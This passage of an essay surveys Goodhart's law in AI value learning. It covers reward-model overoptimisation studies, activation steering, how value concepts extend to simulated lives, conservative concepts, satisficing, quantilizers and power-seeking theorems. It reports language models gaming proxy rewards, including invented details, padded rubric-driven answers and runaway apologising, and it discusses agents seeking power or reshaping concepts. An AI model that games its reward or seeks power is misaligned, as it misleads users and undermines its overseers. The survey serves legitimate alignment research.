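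Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score started to fall, so developers watching only the proxy would have seen no sign of the decline.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in quality, because it would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimised answers lie outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit. This is extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.

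If that is right, fresh data should help. If developers retrain the proxy on new answers $k$ times during optimisation, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of $\beta d \log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

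### How far better reward models move the turning point

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, so larger proxies withstood more optimisation pressure. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit with more recent models. They trained language models to write stories, using judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the stories on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. Ratings for a 4-billion-parameter story-writing model peaked at 1,488 with a judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. All three peaks came in the last 40 or so of about 460 training steps, so these runs had barely reached a turning point, if at all.

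A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples poorly predicted how well it worked as a training target. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately, but models trained against the reasoning judges reached a lower peak in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge was a better target at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

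The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold model's ratings are not fully reliable either. In one run that it rated highly, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests why ordinary accuracy can mislead. Its calculations show that a proxy that scores the best answers wrongly performs acceptably under light optimisation, but that answer quality collapses as optimisation increases. A reward model that ranks excellent answers correctly can guide training well even if it is unreliable about mediocre ones. Most accuracy tests contain few answers as good as those an optimiser will find.

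More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true quality, $\Delta$, that any method can achieve using $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, which they assume follows a bell curve, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more pressure cannot raise this limit. They tested how the gain depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$. If the two were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak gain by only 40%.

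Developers can also average several reward models, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. If each model's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $c$, the average of $n$ models has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

With $c = 0$, the error disappears as $n$ grows, but with $c = 0.5$, at least half the variance always remains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models can approach the best achievable result, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base tend to share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles whose members had separate pretraining are more robust than those whose members differ only in fine-tuning, though all their members still share some failures.

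Penalising a language model for moving away from its starting point has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and the weakest produced the highest gold rating, peaking at 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. A strong penalty can prevent a decline in the gold rating by stopping the model before it has made most of the available gains.

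Rubrics replace one overall score with a list of criteria. A second model, the verifier, checks which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on medical questions with a weak verifier and again with a strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

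They also asked three stronger models to check the criteria that each verifier had newly credited. The share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, so that a model cannot rely on any one of them.

In experiments with models that process both images and text, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better rewards each reduced exploitation. These results support the idea that better-learned concepts hold up under stronger optimisation, but even the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data, had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

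A stronger optimiser may also cancel some of the benefit. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier research in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. When Raychev and colleagues used a reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter model at around step 130. A reward model good enough for today's language models might therefore fail with a more capable one. However, when Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of language model, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

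### Turning up a concept inside a language model

Another way to push a concept is to amplify it directly, a technique known as steering. Researchers record a model's internal activity on texts that express a concept, such as joy, and on texts that do not. The difference between the two averages is a direction, $v$. While the model processes text, they change its activity $h$ at a chosen layer to

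$$h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is now the steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model and tested their predictions on eleven real ones. As the strength increases, most words related to the concept become more likely and then less likely again, while a few keep gaining. A range of moderate strengths can therefore favour the concept without restricting the model to a handful of words.

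At very high strengths, the added direction determines the output regardless of the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "thieves", "spiritual" and "truth" for lying. A model in this state cannot respond to the question, so adding this much of the lying direction does not make it an extremely skilled liar.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) steered three models along 1,035 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activity at the steered layer. As they raised it from 0.1 to 0.5, the answers expressed the concept more strongly but became less fluent and less relevant. At 0.5, the share of repetitive answers depended heavily on the model and the direction.

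| Model | Repetitive when steered towards the first concept in each pair | Repetitive when steered towards its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.6% | 1.9% |

For Qwen, steering towards the opposite worked better at 0.25 than at 0.5. Some answers became odd without becoming repetitive. When steered towards formality and asked whether trying new food is fun or awful, Llama wrote about ensuring that the food "meets the required standards".

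Other studies found sharper declines. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from a 27-billion-parameter model were coherent at a steering strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested directions for honesty and compassion. Adding the same amount of a direction everywhere made the text less coherent as the strength rose, while methods that controlled the size of the shift kept the model's activity much closer to its target. Steering strengths are not comparable between the studies, because the directions differ in length and the researchers applied them at different layers.

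*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested steering by having a model write a text while steered, then read it again without steering. The researchers measured how strongly the concept registered during the second step. At a steering strength of 0.3, this measure moved in the intended direction for 48 of 53 mathematical concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 36 in a 7-billion-parameter model. In another test, they steered texts about a narrow concept towards a broader one that included it. At steering strengths of 1.3 and above, the measured strength of the broader concept no longer moved in the intended direction.

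A steering direction can therefore differ from what the model classifies as the concept. The direction is an imperfect summary of the concept, and steering too strongly along it also makes the model's writing incoherent, so the resulting text about honesty does not show what honesty would require in extreme circumstances.

### A broken concept or an exploited copy

A learned score can fail in two ways that need different remedies. In the first, people can clearly judge whether the concept applies to what the optimiser has found, but the learned copy misclassifies it, as when it labels an altered picture of a ship as a dog. In the second, it is unclear whether the concept applies, as with the bliss drug. A better copy would not help there, because there is no agreed answer to learn. Several observations could distinguish these failures.

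| Test | If the copy is at fault | If the concept has broken |
|---|---|---|
| Informed people judge the optimised result | They mostly agree, and the score is wrong | They disagree, or change their answers with the wording |
| Researchers optimise against several separately trained copies | Each copy leads to different errors | Good copies lead to the same disputed cases |
| Developers retrain the copy on people's judgements of these results | The errors become rarer | The judgements conflict, so the copy averages them or takes a side |

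Most of the evidence suggests that hard optimisation exploits errors in the learned copy of a concept. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The language model trained against it apologised more and more until training collapsed, a failure that is easy to recognise without a theory of what makes an answer good.

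Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, came closest to running the second test. They trained proxies from different model families on the same preference data, and matched two of them, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, for accuracy. They then trained language models against each and compared the gains with two gold reward models:

$$\text{share of the gain that is not real} = 1 - \frac{\text{gold gain}}{\text{proxy gain}}$$

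This share was between 41% and 66%. The gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their KL penalty.

The two proxies led to opposite faults. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of answers about nonexistent studies, towns and other things. Models trained against the Llama proxy did not answer 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Since the proxies had learned from the same verdicts, these faults must come from differences between the copies. Both proxies failed to penalise answers that repeated a user's mistake, but training did not make such answers more common because neither proxy rewarded them.

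The rubric experiments are closer to a case where a cluster's features separate. Even with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something in the answer, and very little penalised errors or padding.

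An answer can therefore become more complete while losing other features that people expect of a good answer, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would lead us to expect when a proxy omits features that people care about. But the judges without the rubric still reached a clear overall verdict. The concept of a good answer was still usable even though its features no longer occurred together, so that separation alone does not show that a concept has become unusable.

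None of the reward-model experiments could easily have detected a broken concept, because they used models' scores as the standard for what was good. A gold model scores any text, however strange, even where people would have no settled view. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

A better test would collect answers optimised increasingly hard against several reward models, show them to well-informed people, and measure how much they disagree. Weak reward models might never reveal a problem with the concept, because an optimiser would find their errors long before it reached a case on which people disagree. If disagreement rose with optimisation pressure mainly for the best reward models, that would be good evidence that the concept itself was failing.

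## Arguments about extending a concept to unfamiliar conditions

If well-informed people disagree about whether a concept applies to a strange case, a learner cannot work out what to do just by copying the concept more accurately. Suppose an AI system has learned what a good life is from ordinary human lives, and somebody then runs a detailed simulation of a person on a computer. The simulated person talks warmly about friends, reports steady contentment and decides how to spend each day. The learner has only seen these behaviors in people with living bodies, but the simulated person has none, and nobody knows whether they experience anything.

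The learner could extend its concept to the simulation, look for a pattern in the world that already determines whether the concept applies, or treat the simulation as outside the concept.

### Energy, temperature and fire

Stuart Armstrong, who favours extending the concept, compares the problem with changes in physics. In his AXRP interview, he points out that the concept of energy after relativity is not quite the same as before, though it clearly continues the old one. Temperature has two successors. Physicists define it as the rate at which energy changes with entropy, $T = dE/dS$, while neuroscientists now study the feeling of heat. Air and fire, as the ancient Greeks understood them, have no successor in physics. So a concept may have one natural extension, several or none.

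Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, sets this out formally. A model has three parts,

$$M = (F, E, Q)$$

where $F$ is a set of features, $E$ is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to work, and $Q$ gives the probability of some features given others. A new model refines an old one if it covers all the old environments and predicts at least as well. A map $q$ takes each new description of a familiar environment back to the old description. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, and a better law also considers the size of the molecules. Here $q$ simply drops the molecules' size.

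Now suppose a reward function $R$ uses the old features. A function $R^*$ on the new features is a "refactoring" of $R$ if, for every familiar environment $e$,

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

The reward splinters when two refactorings give different values to something that is possible in the new model. Suppose $R$ counts lives with friendship and pleasure. One refactoring, $R_1$, counts all such lives, and another, $R_2$, counts only those with a living body. Both fit every life in the data, as does any mixture $aR_1 + (1-a)R_2$, but they all give different values to the simulated person.

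This definition is too sensitive, because a function that counts every good life except those that begin next Tuesday also fits the data. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which can be defined simply in terms of simple features. He admits that the definition leaves terms like "simply" vague, and he isn't sure the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking.

Extending a concept in several steps can introduce an error. A learner might first move to a model that records only friendship and pleasure, and conclude that it should count them wherever they occur. If it later adds bodies to the model, it will see no problem, since its rule already ignores them. Each step looks natural, but the learner had no evidence in the original data that bodies were irrelevant. Armstrong proposes checking every extension directly against the original training conditions.

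A learner also has to work out which features that have always appeared together might appear apart. In Armstrong's example, every picture in a set shows either two zeros or two 1s, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of each digit would work as a feature too. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a 1 show that the top and bottom digits can differ. Likewise, reading about simulations could be enough for a learner to find out that friendship can exist without bodies, before anyone judged whether a simulated life was good. Armstrong thinks that getting the right extension onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing from the list.

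### When there are several extensions

Armstrong says that old concepts in physics usually extend in one way because they approximated something simpler and more fundamental. He doesn't think human values approximate anything of that kind, so he infers that no theory guarantees either that extending them will work or that it will fail.

Some concepts have extended to new conditions more clearly than others. Armstrong sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of "all men are created equal", though the men who wrote the phrase did not intend it. Honour, by contrast, has split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and more, and it is hard to say what an AI system should do today if Homer had told it to increase honour. In slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could be loyal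 to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia all at once until Yugoslavia broke up. Their earlier choices might not have shown which loyalty they would put first.

Armstrong expects the concept of happiness to splinter too. He is confident that being made of carbon will turn out not to matter, and that statues of happy people and stories about them should not count. But he thinks there is no answer yet to whether someone without continuity of experience or a sense of identity could be happy, so people will have to choose one. On this view, lacking a biological body doesn't rule out a simulated life as happy, but whether it is happy may stay open.

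A system that faces several extensions could try to do reasonably well by all of them. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of their scores, which gives each extension diminishing returns. Suppose a unit of resources supports one biological life or 1,000 simulated ones, and a system has 12 units. With $b$ units spent on biological lives and $s$ on simulated ones, the total value is $b + 1000s$ if simulated lives count and $b$ if they don't. A system that adds the two scores spends everything on simulations, and achieves nothing if simulated lives don't count. A system that maximises

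$$\log(b + 1000s) + \log b$$

spends almost exactly half on each. Whichever view is right, it achieves about half of what was possible.

This method fails if something is good under one extension of the concept and bad under another. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagined someone who wants a high bank balance until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replied that a learner should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them. Without such evidence, a value is no more likely to vanish suddenly than to double, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out.

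There are reasons to wonder about a simulated person's welfare. If simulated people suffer despite reporting that they are content, the total value is $b - 1000s$. This is negative for all but a tiny number of simulations, so its logarithm is undefined. Armstrong concedes that conservative mixing does not really work for directly opposed values, and calls it a placeholder for a full method.

### Extending concepts as people would

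Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues that AI systems should extend concepts as people would if they did philosophy carefully. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, test the definition on unusual cases, and revise either the definition or the intuitions about the cases until they fit together. Carlsmith sees extending a concept to such cases as the same problem that a learner faces outside its training data.

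He calls the goal "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. People could still care a great deal about which way an AI system chose. He accepts that different people would extend the same concept differently, and treats choosing whose philosophy to use as similar to choosing whose values to use.

A system following this approach would compare the simulated person with cases on which people have firmer views, such as a character in a novel or a patient whose surgeons replace damaged brain cells with electronic ones. It might propose that experience matters regardless of the material that produces it, then look for cases where people would reject this principle. Two people who started with the same concept of a good life could reach different conclusions, because one would rather give up the principle and the other would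 rather give up the intuition that conflicts with it. The method can find an answer that a particular person would endorse, but it does not show that the concept can be extended in only one way.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to reason this way, but is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do so. Training that disposition is hard because developers get so little feedback on philosophical answers. They cannot check a theory of the good life against later events, as they can a forecast. One reader of Carlsmith's essay worried that systems might surpass people in most areas while remaining poor at philosophy. By then, pausing AI development might depend on the systems recognising their own weakness.

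Carlsmith argues that the need for good philosophy has limits. A concept only has to withstand the optimisation that a system actually applies to it. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone is wrong, and a system that is unsure can often ask. Borderline cases may also matter less. If a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is a borderline case of life, whatever makes it borderline may also make people care less about it.

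That last point isn't very reassuring about simulated people. If they do have experiences, our uncertainty about it doesn't make their suffering less important, and someone could run billions of them. Carlsmith himself makes an exception for manipulation. Very capable systems will have to decide what counts as manipulating people in situations that people can't understand. If the systems get this wrong, asking people for their views is no safeguard, because the systems may already have distorted those views.

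### The argument over "tree"

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the world does more to determine what people mean. In a debate in LessWrong comments, Charlie Steiner argued that having the label "human values" does not guarantee that anything corresponds to it. Wentworth replied that an isolated group of people would still develop a word for "tree". He also argued that babies learn words from so few examples that they must already have grouped the objects in roughly the right way.

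Steiner asked whether an acorn is a tree, and whether it matters if the acorn has sprouted in a plastic bag or in the ground. He also asked about a fallen tree, a log, and a log without its bark. Another culture might well disagree with us about some of these, and the same person might answer differently in different contexts.

Wentworth answered that a cluster can be precise without having a sharp boundary. His example is a cluster of data that follows a bell curve with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08. With 10,000 observations, a statistician could usually estimate that mean to within about 0.03 and still be unsure whether a particular point near the edge belonged to the cluster. Wentworth thinks "tree" refers to the pattern, not to a list of everything that counts as a tree, and that the same is true of what a person wants. In his view, some questions about what a person wants have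 ambiguous answers, and an accurate model would reproduce the ambiguity.

Steiner objected that someone who calls logs trees in one context but not in another may be using two related concepts rather than approximating one. Wentworth thought a single concept would give better predictions, because people can learn facts about saplings by examining logs. Another participant pointed out that even finding a cluster requires someone to choose what to measure. Wentworth accepted that people's models are imperfect, but said the target is the pattern they revise those models towards as they learn. This resembles Boyd's claim that people can refer to goodness while holding many false beliefs about it.

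Wentworth seems right that vague boundaries don't make a concept useless, since people plant trees without settling whether an acorn counts as one. But an optimiser may need an answer in borderline cases. In the bell-curve example, an observation of 12 is nearly six standard deviations from the mean. The mean and variance alone don't show whether it is a very unusual member of the cluster or a member of another one. Similarly, a system could know exactly how friendship, health and pleasure occur together in human lives and still not know whether to create a simulated life.

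Wentworth discusses a related problem elsewhere, using the example of a farmer who wants a new hen to be third in the pecking order. The goal makes sense only because hens form a rough order, in which each hen pecks those below her and not those above. If hens stopped forming an order, the farmer could try to restore it or ask why he wanted the hen to be third. Similarly, people who are unsure whether a simulation is a good life could ask why they wanted good lives. If they wanted there to be happy experiences, they need to know whether the simulation has any. If they wanted to continue a particular human community, they need to know how the simulated person would belong to it.

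Wentworth also argues that new discoveries usually leave old patterns in place. If gold doughnuts arrive at a factory that sorts blue eggs from red cubes, the eggs and cubes are still there. So simulated lives might form a new cluster beside human ones. That would preserve the old concept, but it would not settle how much weight a system should give the new cluster.

### No true values behind the inference

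Steiner argues in *Reducing Goodhart* that people have no fixed set of preferences to find, because the values a learner infers depend on choices it has to make: which physical system counts as the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the results to new situations.

One reader fairly objected that these difficulties show only that the right values are hard to find, not that they don't exist. Steiner replied that he was mainly criticizing the habit of judging an AI system by comparing its results with a unique standard. If two accounts of a person's values fit all the evidence, a learner needs some other way to choose between them, even if one of them is true.

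Steiner would have the system learn people's meta-preferences, which are their wishes about how it should model them. For example, someone might want the system to give more weight to what they say after reflection than to what they do when tired. The system can learn meta-preferences only by interpreting people, so the process is circular, which Steiner accepts. For the simulated life, the system would have to learn how people want it to resolve disagreements about such cases, and they may have no settled wishes about that either.

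Steiner's final essay, *Goodhart*, also rejects the hope of finding a wonderful world in the strange conditions where models of people's preferences disagree. He thinks the idea of human preferences breaks down there, and that a system should avoid those conditions. This conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. Models that disagree about simulated lives may still agree that some unfamiliar changes, such as curing a disease that has always existed, would be good.

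Value concepts may also be harder to learn from a few examples than the concept "tree". *Alignment and Interpretability* discusses *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment between liking and love that is never romantic and develops slowly. Explaining it fully to an outsider requires explaining a good deal of Korean culture. There may still be a real pattern behind the word, but someone would probably need to know a lot about people's lives to notice it.

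### Whether all capable systems find the same patterns

Wentworth's claim about "tree" is an instance of the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which different learners form the same concepts. His standard example is a gas. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles contain nearly all the information that any kind of mind could use to predict its behaviour.

The mathematics concerns "natural latents". Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two parts of a system and $\Lambda$ is a summary of both. The summary is a natural latent if two conditions roughly hold:

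$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) \approx P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \approx 0$$

The first requirement is that the parts are independent given the summary. The second is that either part alone is enough to work out the summary, where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty. Under suitable conditions, such summaries can be translated between learners that model the same data differently.

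A good life fits the second condition poorly if each part is a single feature. A monk with little pleasure may be living well, so we can't judge how well a life is going from pleasure alone. In ordinary lives, we might be able to judge from larger groups of features. But if a programmer can set a simulated person's pleasure and friendliness separately, we may not be able to infer anything about the rest of that person's life even from those groups.

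A 2026 critique accepts the mathematics but denies it shows that the concepts people care about are natural latents. It also disputes similar claims about neural networks, including the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one model of reality. The critique argues that even physics does not provide a single set of concepts. Describing a gas by its temperature involves choosing which details to ignore, and the theories that apply at different scales do not merge smoothly. If so, extending a concept may require choices in physics too, which makes Armstrong's analogy less reassuring.

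The critique also offers a simpler explanation for the similarities between networks: they learn from photographs, text and code that people made with human instruments for human purposes. The best evidence of convergence concerns simple visual features such as edge detectors, which are close to the most efficient way of encoding an image. The evidence for complex concepts is much weaker. In vision networks, some individual neurons respond to odd combinations, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and those combinations differ between networks.

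This matters less for ordinary uses of value concepts. Even according to the critique, systems may converge widely on concepts at the human scale, which are mostly the ones an assistant needs. But people have written about simulated lives almost entirely in fiction and philosophy. If several AI systems agreed that such lives were good, they might only be repeating the same books.

### Narrow boundaries

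A more cautious learner would not try to classify the simulation, but an ordinary classifier would. *Open-Category Classification* notes that a classifier that separates two categories with a flat boundary divides the whole space of possibilities in two, so it assigns a category even to things completely unlike its training examples. The essay favors explanations that are simple, fit the data, and don't extend too far beyond it.

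A conservative concept must be both narrow and simple. Suppose someone accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a category and rejects some even numbers. "Odd numbers" fits the examples but also covers −1 and numbers with a billion digits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower and nearly as simple, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still. A list of the four numbers is the narrowest, but it can't be used to find a fifth example.

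The usual example is an AI system that must make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things was a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that fits the examples may permit poison, and showing the system one poison may not teach it to exclude others. A narrow concept could exclude all poisons because none of the five burritos contained any. The system could also favour familiar methods, such as buying the ingredients from a shop, and report any unusual step for people to check.

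A system whose narrow concept of a good life excludes simulated lives would not create simulated people to increase the number of good lives. But a simulated person who already exists might still be able to suffer, and the system must not treat a life outside the concept as worthless. A narrow concept is cautious only when it describes something the system is trying to produce. A narrow concept of cruelty would cover only familiar kinds, so the system would permit new ones. Armstrong makes the compatible suggestion that a system should become more wary of anything resembling slavery as the world becomes stranger.

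Designers must also decide which features the boundary should hold fixed, because the method cannot settle this for them. Armstrong considered a reward that falls when an environment's background features differ from those in the training data. This would stop a system from replacing happy people with happy-looking robots, since everyone in the data had a brain. But it would also penalise every date after training ended, so designers would have to let some features, such as the date, vary freely. The simulation might qualify if they also let the presence of a biological brain vary, but not otherwise.

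A powerful optimiser might also find dangerous cases inside a narrow boundary. One critic of the burrito proposal argues that if people can reliably identify burritos, given enough time, then rewarding a system for passing their check already gives it reason to make only clear examples. If they can't, and just hope that the system will generalise as they intended, the critic thinks it is unlikely to. People have no such check for simulated lives, so the main benefit of a narrow concept may be that the system leaves them alone.

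### Staying in familiar conditions

People could instead try to prevent the question from arising by not creating borderline cases. Armstrong notes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that they would be harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive. In a Douglas Adams novel, a cow bred to want to be eaten recommends its own liver to diners. Eating it may be better than eating an unwilling animal, but Armstrong thinks it is better still not to breed such animals.

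He proposes this as a default that other preferences can override. Ideas about sexuality, for instance, have changed a great deal, and many people are glad. For simulated people, the default would be not to create any until people had thought more about the question.

This is the most practical answer while nobody has built such a simulation, because waiting does little harm and keeps other options open. It works only if everyone waits, and it gives no guidance about a simulation that someone has already started. A reader of Steiner's essay pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. The rule would then need a way to tell which novelties threaten a concept and which don't.

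### Changing what clusters

All these approaches rely on how things group together, and Armstrong points out that a powerful agent could change the groupings. Penguins, for example, are unusual birds. An agent that wanted them to stop counting as birds could use genetic engineering to create many swimming, waddling animals for cold climates, mostly mammals, all able to breed with penguins and each other. Penguins would then be in the middle of a new cluster. The agent could even make Abraham Lincoln fit better with the birds than with the mammals by creating enough hybrids between birds and humans, and between other mammals and lizards.

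An agent could do the same to the concept of a good life without simulating anyone at first. It might create people with a tenth of their brain cells replaced by electronics, then others with a fifth, and so on up to people with no biological brain cells left. A learner that drew its boundaries around clusters would then see one continuous group with simulated people at the end. Alternatively, the agent could fill the world with chatbots that describe imaginary lives, so that exactly the same simulated people seemed to belong with the chatbots.

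This is a problem for Wentworth's view if a concept gets its meaning from whatever pattern the world contains at the time. The obvious repair is to use the pattern as it was before the agent acted. A reader of Armstrong's post similarly suggested defining categories by ancestry, since no agent can change the past. Penguins would remain birds because they descend from birds. But another reader noted that an agent could make tiny smiling faces whose exact shape depended on what humans were like, and these would also have human origins of a sort. A simulation copied from a living person's brain would have a much better claim to human ancestry, but it would still be unclear whether its life was good.

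## Whether satisficing follows

A system that cannot tell whether its concept of a good life still applies could optimize less strongly for it and settle for a life that is good enough. This is the practical conclusion people most often draw from the cluster view, but it requires premises that the view does not supply.

1. A system has learned a value as a cluster concept, which is reliable only under normal conditions.
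2. Maximising the learned score takes the system outside those conditions.
3. Outside them, a higher score no longer shows that an outcome is better.
4. So the system should not maximise the score.
5. A system that accepts any outcome above a threshold stays within normal conditions.
6. What people lose by stopping at the threshold matters less than the harm they avoid.
7. So the system should satisfice.

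The argument against maximising is fairly good for a system that can rearrange the world, but not for one that only picks from a short list of existing options. The step from there to satisficing is much weaker. A threshold restricts the score, not how the system achieves it, so a satisficer may still leave normal conditions. How much people lose when the system stops early depends on what was available beyond the threshold. Designers also have other alternatives to maximising, such as penalising departures from ordinary behaviour or trying to extend the concept.

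### Simon's reasons for satisficing

Herbert Simon argued for satisficing on different grounds. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he objected that economists credited people with far more knowledge and computing ability than they have. In one example, a person selling a house treats any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon gives two reasons why the seller might treat $16,000 and $25,000 alike. Offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Alternatively, extra money may matter so little to the seller that a simple division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory prices is close enough.

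Chess shows how much effort this can save. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves from the middle of a game has about $10^{24}$ legal variations. He could cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 by looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, adds that people who cannot compute the best choice in the real world can find either the best choice in a simplified model or a good enough choice in a more realistic one.

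In all these cases the score is a good guide, but searching takes a lot of time or computation. If computation were unlimited and the seller could see every offer at once, Simon's reason for taking $16,000 would disappear. With a cluster concept, the score itself stops being a good guide, and easier search makes this worse because the system examines more strange options.

Simon's account also suggests why satisficing looks safe when people do it. Someone looking for a flat starts with ordinary flats in familiar districts and stops at the first acceptable one, so the choice is nearly always ordinary. That result depends mostly on the order of the search, and an AI system that generates its own plans might not start with familiar ones.

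### What a threshold leaves open

Suppose a system considers 1,000 plans for improving someone's life, and 100 of them score above its threshold. Ninety of those are ordinary, such as moving closer to friends, and ten are extreme, such as taking the bliss drug. A satisficer that is equally likely to choose any of the acceptable plans picks an extreme one 10% of the time.

Raising the threshold may increase the danger, because extreme plans often have the highest scores. If only ten ordinary plans and the ten extreme ones pass a higher threshold, the satisficer picks an extreme plan half the time. Lowering the threshold helps only if it admits proportionally more ordinary plans. If a system can do almost anything, most acceptable plans might be ones no person would think of.

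Turner and Tadepalli (2022) make a related point about counting options in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They imagine a game of Pac-Man in which a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. A maximiser prefers death in two of the six and survival in the other four.

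Suppose a satisficer accepts any ending worth at least 5 and chooses among them with equal probability. Death is acceptable in four of the six assignments, always alongside one other ending, so the satisficer dies half the time in those four. Averaged over all six, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser. Any rule that depends only on the scores gives the same average, because the agent survives in two of the three endings.

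Turner and Tadepalli call an agent power-seeking if it moves towards states from which it can reach many others, as Pac-Man does by staying alive. Their theorems cover decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a parameter such as the utility function can redirect the choice from one set of outcomes to a larger one. An essay with the same title as their paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists satisficers among the agents covered. But the theorems are based on counting shuffled versions of a goal, most of which nobody would give to a machine. So although they show that a threshold does not remove the tendency to keep options open, they do not show that a satisficer trained on human values would try to take power.

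### Quantilizers and their guarantee

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to fix this weakness. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction.

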